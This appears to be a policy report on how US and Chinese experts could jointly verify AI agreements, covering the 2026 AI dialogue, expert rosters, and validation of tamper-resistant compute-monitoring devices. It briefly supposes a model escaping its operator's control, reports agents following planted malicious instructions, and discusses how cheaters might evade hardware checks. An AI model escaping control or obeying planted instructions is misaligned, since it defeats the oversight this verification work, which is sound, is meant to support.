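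Joint research can also help a rival in unwanted ways. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* considers whether a project would advance dangerous abilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner a chance to do harm. It finds verification methods and shared protocols among the more suitable subjects. A tamper-evident seal, for example, can be useful to both sides without making either side's models more capable. Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to develop jointly, because a good test for help with biological weapons may contain knowledge that neither side wants to spread.

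Harack and colleagues, in a report from a group at Oxford University, recommend that states make room for technical exchange among academics and civil society from all countries. This would require little of governments, which would mainly need to let people meet and share unclassified work. Including all countries is important because an exchange between only Americans and Chinese may build trust between the two powers, but it won't produce the outsiders who could settle a dispute between them.

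### The official dialogue and the incident channel

At their Beijing summit in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit before Washington issued a matching statement. It also warns that suspicions about intent, access and verification could complicate the talks.

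Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held the first AI dialogue in September, during trade negotiations in New York, CCTV News reported. This arrangement gives the talks two powerful sponsors but also ties them to disputes over tariffs and chips. A few days later, during President Xi's state visit to Washington, the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. The next round was set for November, according to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

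*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House did not define an incident. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed the questions it thought the November round should answer. The two countries would have to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, which events to report, how quickly and with what information, and what would happen to a side that failed to report one.

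On 10 November, Bessent said that the United States and China expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest the official plans come to a role for technical experts. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that no public statement explained who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

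Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump said afterwards that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant. The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), includes one sentence from Xi on AI, about guarding against security risks and keeping the technology under human control. It doesn't mention a session of the dialogue.

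It is therefore unclear whether the November round took place. The leaders' meeting may have replaced it, since Bessent had said that meeting would advance the dialogue. But on 24 November, a caption in a commentary by Gilad Abiri (2026) in the Chinese publication Caixin still gave November as the date of the next round, and no report of a separate session seems to have appeared by early December. The leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

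The clearest result from Shenzhen is also one of the hardest to verify. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not take major military action without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The two countries had made a similar promise about nuclear weapons in November 2024, and *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggested building on it with official talks about military AI. An outsider could check such a promise only by inspecting military command systems, which both governments would probably be least willing to open.

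An incident channel would be a better first task for experts. Suppose China reports that a model has escaped its operator's control, and the United States suspects the report covers up a deliberate attack. A small joint team could examine selected logs and say whether they fit China's account. The two governments would have to choose the team before the first serious incident.

Some American arguments for the US-China AI dialogue could make this harder. In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former US officials describe the talks as a source of insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably hope to learn about America's. Each side's technical staff will therefore arrive with instructions about what not to mention. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests limited exchanges about new threats and testing practice in the government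 dialogue, with less sensitive subjects left to Track II talks.

### What keeps the experts apart

Export controls are the most immediate legal problem. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in foreign data centres. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named the new curbs among the threats to the improvement in relations. The rules could also obstruct a shared test site. If Chinese experts wanted to use a cluster of American chips in Singapore, for example, the organisers might need a licence from Washington, even for verification.

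The controls on showing technology to foreign nationals exempt published research, so a joint team can freely discuss open models and public code. It would have much more trouble discussing unpublished details of a leading chip, which are what a hardware examiner wants to see.

Both American and Chinese restrictions make it harder for Chinese experts to travel to the United States. Since 2020 the United States has barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that it associates with the Chinese military. Several of China's best engineering universities have such links. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. Meeting in a third country would remove the need for an American visa, but it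 would not resolve the Chinese authorities' concern about secrets.

Secrecy laws can make even an honest conversation risky. China widened its espionage law in 2023 to cover documents and data related to national security, without defining the limits precisely. An engineer in Shanghai who explained a data-centre fault to a foreign colleague could not be sure the explanation was legal. Americans with security clearances face similar dangers, and company staff on both sides have signed confidentiality agreements. A general invitation to cooperate doesn't remove these risks, so the experts would need written permission from their own governments.

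The last obstacle is the shortage of experts outside the United States and China. MacroPolo, an American research group, studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Of those it ranked in the top fifth, 42 per cent worked in the United States, 28 per cent in China and 30 per cent in all other countries combined. That 30 per cent may overstate the supply of assessors, since examining a frontier developer is different from writing a strong research paper. Experience with frontier models is even more concentrated, because most of them come from American and Chinese companies.

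The same study found that 47 per cent of the top group had taken their first degree in China, compared with 18 per cent in the United States, so many of them must have moved abroad to work. They know both languages and both research cultures, which would make them valuable on any joint team. But each government may suspect them of loyalty to the other, and having relatives in China could expose them to pressure. Excluding all of them would remove some of the best-qualified people from an already small field.

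### Whether an ally's expert is neutral

The United States has defence treaties with six of the other countries in the institutes' network, and most EU members belong to NATO, so the Chinese government would see a panel of experts from Britain, Japan and Australia as effectively American. On 16 November, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about an AI supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied by objecting to closed and exclusive groups in AI, the China News Service reported.

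China can reasonably doubt that experts from US allies would be impartial. Allies share intelligence with the United States and depend on it for defence and AI chips, and an ally's institute has to keep working with the American one after the dispute. Judges at the International Court of Justice also tend to split the way their governments do in UN votes.

The American institute's behaviour gives China another reason to be wary. In September 2025 the institute published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. Others can download DeepSeek's models to check the result, which may well be correct. But the US Commerce Secretary, whose department runs the institute, used the report to declare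 that American AI dominated. That made it harder for Chinese readers to treat the institute as a neutral laboratory.

Experts from an allied country can still produce findings that a rival accepts. Norway belonged to NATO, but its seismologists contradicted some American accusations about Soviet nuclear tests, and others could inspect their data. An American ally's experts are thus most credible to China when they report an American violation or when Chinese scientists can examine the evidence. A Japanese report that cleared a secret American data centre would meet neither condition.

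Singapore may be the best available middle ground. It has a technically active institute and good relations with both the United States and China, and in April 2025 it hosted a conference where researchers from American companies and Chinese universities worked on shared AI safety research priorities. But it has close defence ties with the United States and buys American chips. Brazil, India, Switzerland and the Gulf states each have some AI expertise and interests of their own, which might include hopes of investment from one side. Since perfectly neutral countries are probably impossible to find, a panel could mix countries with different dependencies, so that no single government could put pressure on a majority.

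### A roster, a network of laboratories or an agency

A *standing roster* is a list of experts whom governments have approved in advance. The experts keep their ordinary jobs and join a team when called on. The UN has used this method to investigate alleged chemical and biological attacks since the 1980s. Member states nominate experts and laboratories, and the Secretary-General can send a team at a member state's request.

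Syria's civil war tested the system in 2013. The Syrian government asked for an investigation in March, and the Secretary-General agreed within days, but arguments over which sites the team could visit delayed its arrival in Damascus until 18 August. On 21 August, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit the suburb of Ghouta. The team reported clear evidence of sarin on 16 September. Russia had wanted Russian and Chinese experts included, but the UN chose people from outside the Security Council's five permanent members. Russia later called the report one-sided. The case shows that a roster can supply competent people quickly but can't secure their access or guarantee that a great power will accept their findings.

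A *network of laboratories* relies on institutions instead of individuals. Governments would designate existing institutes, which would share methods, take blind tests and examine evidence in parallel, much as laboratories that test for chemical weapons do. China has suitable candidates, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which in July 2025 published tests of recent Chinese and American models for dangerous abilities. Staff stay in practice because they do this work all year, and the laboratories can own expensive equipment for taking chips apart. The weakness of a network is that each laboratory answers to the government that funds it.

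A *new agency* would have its own inspectors, budget and legal rights. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, less than four years after President Eisenhower proposed it. The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force more than four years after countries signed it, and its organisation now has about 500 staff and spends more than €80 million a year. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would create a similar agency for AI.

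The costs in the table are rough estimates. A roster of 100 people who each train for ten days a year, at $1,500 a day, would cost $1.5 million for their time, plus travel and exercises. Ten laboratories with 25 specialists each, at $300,000 a person including overheads, would cost $75 million.

| | Speed | Yearly cost | Acceptability to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roster | Under a year if governments agree on names | A few million dollars | Fairly high, since each side can reject candidates and commits itself to little |
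| Network of laboratories | One to three years, mostly for joint tests and common methods | Tens of millions, much of it already in national budgets | Moderate to high, since each side keeps its own laboratory and can compare results |
| Agency | Four years or more, including a treaty | Probably $100 million or more | Low at present, since it would need rights of access and a shared chain of command |

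An agency is rated low mainly because of the US government's attitude. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue must not drift towards global governance. China is more willing to support international bodies, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. But China's support for a body that promotes cooperation doesn't mean it would accept foreign inspectors, and the United States would have the same doubts about an agency in Shanghai as China would about one in Washington.

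A roster is the fastest option but has a serious flaw for AI, because an expert's knowledge can go out of date within a year. An employer may also refuse to release someone at short notice, particularly to examine a business partner. Laboratories deal with both problems, so it makes sense to build a roster and laboratories together. Governments could require everyone on the roster to work at, or train regularly with, a laboratory that has recently passed a blind test.

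The governments could begin with a single exercise in which an American, a Chinese and a Singaporean laboratory test the same downloadable model, using older chips to avoid most export restrictions. The laboratories would exchange their records, explain every large difference in the scores and publish the result. If each contributed eight people, the exercise would produce 24 candidates for the roster who had already worked through a disagreement with a rival. The governments could do this under Bessent's proposed exchange on testing methods, without a treaty or a new institution.

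An agency would become worth its cost if the two countries signed an agreement limiting computing or training. Inspectors would then need the right to enter buildings at short notice, which neither a roster nor a laboratory can give them.

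## What it takes to validate a security claim

Whether governments choose a roster, a network of laboratories or an agency, the experts will depend on monitoring devices that both sides need reasons to trust. A device's maker will claim that nobody can fool it and that it leaks nothing. *Validation* means that other people test such a claim with their own methods. This is harder for security than for most other properties. An engineer can show that a bridge carries 40 tonnes by driving a 40-tonne load across it. Security has no comparable test, because the claim covers every possible attacker, including those with more time, money or skill than the testers. If a red team tries for a month and fails, it has shown only that those people could not break the device in that time and with that access.

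A short security test can be misleading. In 2025, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran an open contest with the UK AI Security Institute in which the public attacked 22 AI models over about a month (Gray Swan, 2025). Participants made 1.8 million attempts, of which 62,000, or about 3.4 per cent, succeeded. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a tester who stopped after 20 would see no success about half the time. Attackers differ in skill, so 20 attempts by a weak team would reveal even less.

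A mathematical proof can give a stronger answer than tests, because it can cover every possible input to a program and not only the cases that somebody tried. Until recently, such proofs took too much work for most projects. The first full proof for seL4, a small operating-system core of about 8,700 lines of code, took some 20 person-years and appeared in 2009. AI has made this work much faster. Anthropic's frontier red team used the company's Claude models to prove security properties in more than 100 open-source libraries within a few weeks. Ferreira (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* that engineers working with an AI system called AlphaProof Code produced a proof of the encryption protocol behind the messaging app Signal.

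A proof depends on its specification, the exact statement of what the program must and must not do. If the specification leaves out how long a calculation takes, for example, the program may leak secrets through its timing even though the proof is correct. A proof about code doesn't cover the chip it runs on or the seal on the hardware's enclosure.

### Four stages to examine

A monitoring device can go wrong in its design, its implementation, its production or its installation. Each stage needs a different kind of examination.

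| Stage | Question | How experts check | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Would the device be secure if someone built it exactly as specified? | They study the specification, look for attacks and try to prove properties | Faults in the code or circuits |
| Implementation | Do the code and circuits follow the design without adding faults? | They read the code, rebuild it and examine sample chips | Changes made in the factory |
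| Production | Does every unit match the approved version? | They watch the factory, test a random sample and take some units apart | Tampering after delivery |
| Installation | Is the approved unit in place, correctly connected and untouched? | They inspect seals, compare software hashes and attack the device under working conditions | Anything that happens after they leave |

The Debian fault of 2006, for example, arose in the implementation, so a review of the design alone would have missed it. A statement that experts have "checked" a device therefore means little unless they say which stages they examined.

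### A cipher contest and a distrusted standard

The best-known success of open design review is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher that protects much of the world's internet traffic and stored data. Its predecessor, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), came from a single company, IBM, in the 1970s. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, worked with IBM to change some of the cipher's tables and shorten its key. Berson (2020) recalls in *The AES Project* that outsiders suspected a trap door in the tables. IBM published the reasons for the tables' design only in 1994, after researchers had discovered a new kind of attack that the tables resisted well. The short key was a real weakness, but the tables were well chosen, and secrecy had made them look suspicious for almost 20 years.

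The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose the replacement through a public contest, which Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (2001) describe in *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*. NIST announced the project in January 1997 and held a public workshop before setting the criteria, of which security was the most important. Teams from 12 countries submitted 15 ciphers, and anyone could publish an attack on them. One contestant broke a rival's cipher while its designers were presenting it. NIST named five finalists in August 1999 and received 136 sets of public comments on them. It rejected a points system because people disagreed about how to weight the criteria, and instead explained its reasoning in writing. In October 2000 it chose Rijndael, designed by two Belgian cryptographers.

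Berson attributes much of the trust in the AES competition's result to the NSA's decision not to enter a cipher. Some of its staff badly wanted to compete, but the agency was advising NIST on the entries. The contestants also had good reason to attack one another's work, and few people were better qualified to do it. Many of them already met at cryptography conferences, and about 200 people attended each of the three AES meetings. The AI verification community is younger. In May, more than 100 researchers and engineers attended the *AViD Workshop 2026* on how third parties can produce trustworthy evidence about AI systems.

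In 2003 the NSA approved AES for secret information and, with the longer keys, for top-secret information. NIST staff examined the cipher again in Mouha and Dworkin (2021), *Review of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, because new research can affect a standard's security. Nobody appears to have published a practical attack on the full cipher.

Some software that runs AES has been less secure than the cipher itself. In 2005 the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein showed that common AES programs could reveal their keys through small differences in running time. NIST's selection team had judged the operation that caused the leak to be safe from timing attacks, and nobody had corrected the mistake during nearly two years of open review. NIST began testing AES products for conformance after it published the standard in November 2001, but those tests check whether a program gives the right output,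 so a program that leaks its key through timing can pass.

In 2006 NIST published the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG as one of four approved ways to produce the unpredictable numbers that programs need to create secret keys. The NSA had promoted it and supplied two constants without convincingly explaining how it had chosen them. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose the constants could hold a secret that made the output predictable. Nobody outside the NSA could tell whether such a secret existed, and NIST left the standard in place.

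In September 2013, newspapers reported that the NSA had worked to weaken an encryption standard, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden. NIST advised against using the generator within days and later withdrew it. Open review had identified the danger only a year after publication, so the failure was mostly in how NIST handled the warning. In 2015, the equipment maker Juniper disclosed that someone had tampered with its firewall software. Researchers found that the intruder had replaced one of the constants in Juniper's version of the generator, which made a weakness that one party could exploit useful to another.

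The two histories suggest that the designers of a monitoring device should explain every choice, and that an organisation with a stake in the result shouldn't make the final decision. Baker and colleagues mention a NIST contest as one way to red-team AI verification tools. After Dual_EC_DRBG, the Chinese government would probably not trust a contest that NIST ran alone, and it already promotes a Chinese cipher, SM4. American and Chinese institutions could run a contest together. Berson, writing about secure hotlines between nuclear powers, advises holding the meetings in different participants' countries and expecting the work to take years. Even the AES contest took almost five years from announcement to final standard.

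### The centre that examined Huawei's equipment

An open contest suits a design that its authors are willing to publish. Huawei's telecoms equipment contained trade secrets, so the British government relied on the security-cleared staff at the Banbury centre. In 2013 a parliamentary committee objected that these staff worked for the company they were checking. The government responded by creating an oversight board in 2014. The government's head of cyber security chaired it, and its members came from government, Huawei and British telecoms companies. Each year an accounting firm examined the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters, and it raised no major concerns.

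The board's reports were broadly reassuring until 2017, but in 2018 it announced that it could give only limited assurance that the centre had managed the risks to national security. One reason was that the centre couldn't confirm that the source code it had read was the code running in British networks. A compiler turns the source code that programmers write into the program that a machine runs. When the centre compiled Huawei's source code, it couldn't reliably reproduce the program that Huawei had delivered. Its years of careful reading had therefore given the government less assurance than they appeared to. AI may reduce this problem, because AlphaProof Code can prove properties of the compiled program itself, according to TWiT.tv's *What Is Formal Code Verification and Why Does it Matter* (2026).

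In 2019 the board found no material progress on the earlier problems and described serious defects in how Huawei wrote software. One product contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four versions. An engineer who fixed a fault in one copy could easily overlook the others. The 2020 report disclosed that the centre had found a weakness of national significance the previous year.

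The British cyber security agency did not believe that the Chinese state had caused these defects. An attacker could still have exploited them, and an examiner often can't tell a careless mistake from a backdoor disguised as one. An agreement on AI monitoring devices would therefore do better to require the repair of every serious weakness, whether or not anyone can prove it was deliberate.

The centre's work shows that experts paid by the prover can publish damaging findings if another body controls the reporting. In July 2020 the British government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and ordered operators to remove existing equipment by the end of 2027. The immediate cause was American sanctions that would force Huawei to change its chip supply, rather than the centre's findings. The agency no longer expected to be able to vouch for the products, because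 its knowledge was of equipment with different parts. A monitoring device would need a new examination after a similar change.

### What thousands of attackers missed in Switzerland

In early 2019 Swiss Post, the national postal company, put a new internet voting system through a public intrusion test. About 3,200 people registered, and for four weeks they could attack the system for cash rewards. They submitted 173 reports. Swiss Post accepted 16, all about minor problems, and nobody managed to change a vote.

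Swiss Post had also made the system's source code available, and cryptographers were reading it at the same time. The system shuffled votes to hide who had cast them, and produced a mathematical proof meant to show that nobody had altered a vote during the shuffle. Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague found a serious fault in this proof that would have let an insider who controlled part of the system alter votes and still produce a proof that passed. Other researchers found the same fault independently. Later in March another fault emerged, this time in the version that four cantons already used, and Swiss Post withdrew that version before the vote in May.

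The two exercises gave opposite impressions because they tested different things. The attackers had four weeks and worked mainly from outside, while the cryptographers asked whether the system would expose a dishonest insider. The cryptographers' question matters more for AI verification, where the prover is the insider. A contest in which strangers attack a monitoring device over the internet would show little about what an operator could do with the device in its own building.

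Swiss Post had commissioned an earlier certification, which also missed the faults. The federal government stopped the trials and changed the rules. The Federal Chancellery, which oversees elections, now appoints the independent examiners and publishes their reports. Swiss Post has to publish the code and pay people who report faults. This corrects the problem Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat, where the plants chose their own auditors.

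The Chancellery's experts separately examined the protocol, the software, the computer centres and the system's resistance to intrusion. In their first reports, in April 2022, they found major improvements but asked for more work, so Swiss Post revised the system and the experts examined it again. In March 2023 the government let three cantons resume trials, which began with the vote that June. It also limited internet voting to 10 per cent of the national electorate. This cap reduces the harm from any fault the examiners missed. The parties to an AI agreement could similarly rely on a new device for minor rules before using it for major ones.

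### Certificates that cross borders

Common Criteria is the main attempt to make one country's security evaluation count in another. Government agencies in six Western countries developed it in the 1990s. A manufacturer writes a document describing which threats its product can resist and under what conditions. A licensed laboratory tests the product against that document, and a government body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. The seven assurance levels describe how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, not how strong the product is, so a product can get a high level for resisting a short list of threats.

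More than 30 countries recognise these certificates. Until 2014 they recognised them up to level 4. Since then, they have normally recognised them only up to level 2, unless the product meets requirements the countries have written together for its type. A laboratory may examine a chip at level 5, but most foreign governments have agreed to accept the result only as level 2. Some European countries accept one another's higher certificates for products such as smart cards. A country can also decline to recognise a certificate on national security grounds.

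China has adopted the text of the standard for its own evaluations but doesn't belong to the recognition arrangement. An American and a Chinese laboratory could follow nearly the same method without either government accepting the other's certificate. Even with a shared method, each government would have to watch the other's laboratories at work, or repeat the tests, before it could trust the results.

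Products with these certificates have also had serious faults. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the French security firm NinjaLab found that certain chips from the German company Infineon could leak a secret key to someone with physical access and the right equipment. Nobody had noticed the weakness in 14 years and about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels. If each evaluation had an independent 10 per cent chance of finding it, the chance that all 80 would miss it was about one in 4,600, so the laboratories probably shared a blind spot. A second opinion on a monitoring device is therefore worth more from people who use different methods than from another laboratory with the same checklist.

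### Three routes to a device both blocs trust

A *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or FlexHEG, is a proposed security processor that would sit beside an AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. It would check how the chip is used and could block forbidden uses. Confidential computing today requires both sides to trust the chip's maker, which rival states may refuse to do. In *Part III* of a report for the British research agency ARIA, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe three ways to get a device that both sides could accept.

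The cheapest approach is to have international experts examine an existing security design. Aarne and Petrie doubt that most commercial designs would pass. The manufacturers had weaker attackers in mind and were racing competitors to market, and the security features are often entangled with secret parts of the main processor. Open-source designs such as OpenTitan, a security chip whose plans anyone can read, are a better place to start. But a very suspicious government may still fear a subtle weakness that no examiner of the finished design would recognise, as with the constants in the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG.

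The blocs could instead design the device together from the start. Each side would have to justify its choices to the other, and the engineers could replace any feature that had no good explanation. Britain and Norway designed their information barrier this way, though as allies. Joint design is slower than examination, and it gives both sides' engineers detailed knowledge of the device's weak points.

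If the blocs can't work together, they can duplicate parts. All data would pass through two processors that follow the same specification, one from each bloc, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor would be useless unless the other had a matching one. Countries outside both blocs could also rely on the device, as long as they didn't expect the blocs to collude. This would cost more. Aarne and Petrie give the example of security costs rising from 5 to 10 per cent of the AI chip's price. The device also needs a component to compare the two outputs, and both sides must trust the enclosure around it. The report suggests several enclosures, one inside another, from different blocs.

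Duplication would also let a bloc stop its rival's computers by making its own processor's output differ from the other's, which would lock the device even though the rival had done nothing wrong. An agreement would need a quick way to find out which processor was at fault. Aarne and Petrie see a related danger in letting each bloc build the whole security processor for the other's chips, since hidden flaws might let the builder restrict those chips. They think such an exchange would work better for the enclosures, because each bloc would want to build one that its rival couldn't open.

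One device can combine these routes. Code and circuit plans are relatively easy to check once written, so existing ones may be good enough. Tamper-resistant enclosures are much harder to check because tamper resistance has less established science than cryptography and few methods of proof. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect that the enclosure may need a new joint design.

Some researchers want to avoid needing a trusted processor at all. Cankaya and colleagues, whose device splits the light in a data centre's fibres, expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* makes a related proposal and invites critics to attack the design before anyone attacks a device in the laboratory. A fault found on paper is far cheaper to fix than one in thousands of finished devices. The Machine Intelligence Research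 Institute has published a version of the proposal as *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*.

### Checking the factory

A trustworthy design doesn't help if someone alters the devices during manufacture. Aarne and Petrie propose that staff from each major bloc watch the factory, and that an organisation other than the manufacturer test every security processor. Randomly assigning batches to laboratories and devices to customers would prevent a saboteur from steering altered units past the checks or to a chosen buyer. Sealed packaging would protect the devices in transit.

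The most thorough tests are too slow and destructive for every unit. Examiners would take a random sample, for example one device in 1,000, try to make it misbehave, check that it disables itself when someone tampers with it, and compare detailed images of the chip with the approved design. Let *p* be the share of devices that go to the laboratory and *n* the number of compromised ones. As with the random checks on hashed records, the chance of selecting at least one is

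1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* = 0.001 and 1,000 compromised devices, the chance of testing at least one of them is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. With 3,000 it is about 95 per cent. The total number of devices doesn't appear in the formula, so a saboteur can't lower this chance by hiding 1,000 bad units among ten million good ones instead of one million. But the laboratory would have to test 10,000 devices instead of 1,000.

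These figures assume that the laboratory always recognises a bad device. If it recognises each bad device with probability *d*, the chance of catching the batch falls to 1 − (1 − *pd*)^*n*. The table shows how this chance changes when the laboratory recognises only half of the bad devices, and when the sample is larger.

| Compromised devices | 1 in 1,000 tested, all recognised | 1 in 1,000 tested, half recognised | 1 in 100 tested, all recognised |
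|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 1% |
| 100 | 10% | 5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 78% | over 99.9% |

The middle column holds only if each miss is independent of the others. The Infineon case suggests that the laboratory might instead have no method that reveals this type of fault. The chance of detection would then be zero, however many devices it sampled. Aarne and Petrie accept that imaging might fail to reveal a backdoor.

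The cost of testing can also make sampling less effective. Aarne and Petrie would let laboratories reserve the most expensive steps, such as full imaging, for some of the sampled chips. If laboratories imaged one sampled chip in ten, and only imaging could reveal the backdoor, the effective sampling rate would be one in 10,000. The chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices would drop from 63 to about 10 per cent.

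A government that planned a large secret training run would need many compromised devices, so sampling would probably expose it. Stealing a powerful model might take only one compromised device, which a sample of one in 1,000 would almost certainly miss. The factory watch, the tests on every unit and the random deliveries would therefore have to provide most of the protection against theft.

Authorities can also measure *d* instead of assuming it. Aarne and Petrie want regular exercises in which selected groups, including intelligence agencies, try to compromise the production process and earn a reward if they succeed. If such a group planted 20 altered devices and the laboratory recognised 15, a reasonable estimate of *d* for that kind of alteration would be 75 per cent. The exercise would work like the OPCW's proficiency tests and would provide equally little evidence about faults that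 the organisers hadn't thought of.

Checks have to continue after delivery. Aarne and Petrie propose a register of devices, with random visits to confirm that each device is in its declared place and shows no sign of tampering. Each device could record when it was switched off, and the operator would have to explain those periods. Cameras could watch the racks between visits, as long as they revealed nothing about the computing.

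### A testbed in a working data centre

Very few teams have attacked a complete AI verification system under realistic conditions. Baker and colleagues expect that a cheater could get around the hardware-based checks until research, pilot projects and red-teaming have made substantial progress. Lucid Computing is trying to provide some of this experience at a government-funded research institute in Europe, and its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the plan.

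The first set-up adds monitoring equipment to two servers, each with eight H100 chips, that carry real work. It covers three claims: where the computing takes place, how the operator uses the chips, and which model is loaded. To check the second claim, the system compares the operator's signed list of jobs with measurements from the machines. It combines several sources of evidence, so a single compromised part shouldn't defeat it. It records measurements of the network traffic without keeping the contents.

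Lucid builds and repairs the system, while the host institute plans the attacks. Lucid doesn't see the test plan beforehand, so it can't prepare the equipment for particular tests. They also agreed on publication terms before testing began, so neither can later withhold a failure.

Lucid has also published targets in advance, which makes it harder to call a poor result a success:

- Estimates of computing from power use should be within 10 per cent of measured benchmarks.
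- The system should notice if someone moves the chips without permission.
- It should notice network traffic above an agreed limit.
- Lucid should fix every weakness that the red team finds and that ranks as high or critical in severity.

If a poor red team found nothing, Lucid would have nothing to fix and would meet the last target without having shown much. The published results will therefore need to include the attackers' skills, what access they had and how long they worked. It would also help to plant a few known faults and report how many the team found.

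The power target is reasonable for a first trial but too loose for a treaty. An error of 10 per cent on 16 chips equals the work of fewer than two chips. If the same error were consistently in one direction across 100,000 chips, it could hide the work of 10,000. Other measurements would have to rule that out.

The project's designers don't present the system as ready for a treaty. They accept that nobody has worked out how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips, that it can't reveal undeclared computers elsewhere, and that they can limit accidental information leaks but not eliminate them. The project also tests the system with a cooperative host. The Chinese or American government would want its own specialists to attack the equipment, because a red team from a third country might lack their skills or hold back its best methods.

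Lucid gives the project 18 months. Neither the company nor the institute appears to have published any red-team results by early December 2026, so there is no evidence yet on whether the system withstands attack. A progress review by Amodo, which Lucid cites, ranks adversarial testing among the least developed parts of the field and reports that nobody had begun to red-team the method of rerunning declared jobs. Lucid plans to build prototypes of that method for its partners' clusters and have red teams attack the prototypes too.

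Other researchers can already run tests in a real building. Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* offers qualified researchers free use of a separate site in Sunnyvale, California, if they commit to publishing their results. The site has one equipment cabinet, and the company doesn't guarantee any AI chips. It is suitable for testing power meters, network equipment and physical security, which experts from several countries could examine without access to anyone's models.

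## How far a finding should change minds

Even a monitoring device that withstands rigorous red-team testing only produces evidence, and each government still has to judge the experts' report. *Justified confidence* is how strongly someone who understood the evidence and its weaknesses would believe the finding. *Political acceptance* is a government's public agreement with it. The two can differ. A government may denounce a report it privately believes, or endorse a weak one because an ally wants it to.

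### What one clean report is worth

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a verifier sees a 20 per cent chance that a data centre is breaking the rules. A check catches 70 per cent of violations and raises a false alarm at 5 per cent of honest sites. The calculation is easiest to follow with 1,000 such data centres:

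1. 200 break the rules and 800 keep them.
2. The assessor catches 140 of the 200 violators and misses 60.
3. It wrongly accuses 40 of the 800 honest operators and clears 760.
4. It therefore issues 60 + 760 = 820 clean reports, of which 60 are wrong.
5. After a clean report, the chance of a violation is 60 ÷ 820, or about 7 per cent.

The same calculation in probabilities is (0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.06 ÷ 0.82, or about 7 per cent. A report of a violation raises the chance that there was one from 20 per cent to 140 ÷ 180, or about 78 per cent.

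This assumes that the assessor reports what it finds. Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the assessor would report "clean" regardless, perhaps because the prover pays the assessor. A violator then gets a clean report with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.475, and an honest operator with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.95 = 0.9625. The chance of a violation after a clean report is (0.2 × 0.475) ÷ (0.2 × 0.475 + 0.8 × 0.9625) = 0.095 ÷ 0.865, or about 11 per cent.

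| Suspicion that the assessor always reports "clean" | Chance that a violator gets a clean report | Chance that an honest operator gets one | Chance of a violation after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 95% | 7% |
| 25% | 47.5% | 96.25% | 11% |
| 75% | 82.5% | 98.75% | 17% |

At 75 per cent suspicion the report is almost worthless, since the verifier started at 20 per cent.

### Why rivals read the same report differently

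An ally of the prover might start with a 5 per cent chance of a violation and trust the assessor completely. A clean report lowers that chance to under 2 per cent. A rival that starts at 60 per cent, with 75 per cent suspicion of the assessor, ends at about 56 per cent, and both have reasoned correctly from the same report. If the rival trusted the assessor fully, the report would lower its estimate to 32 per cent, so evidence about the assessor can matter more than further detail about the data centre.

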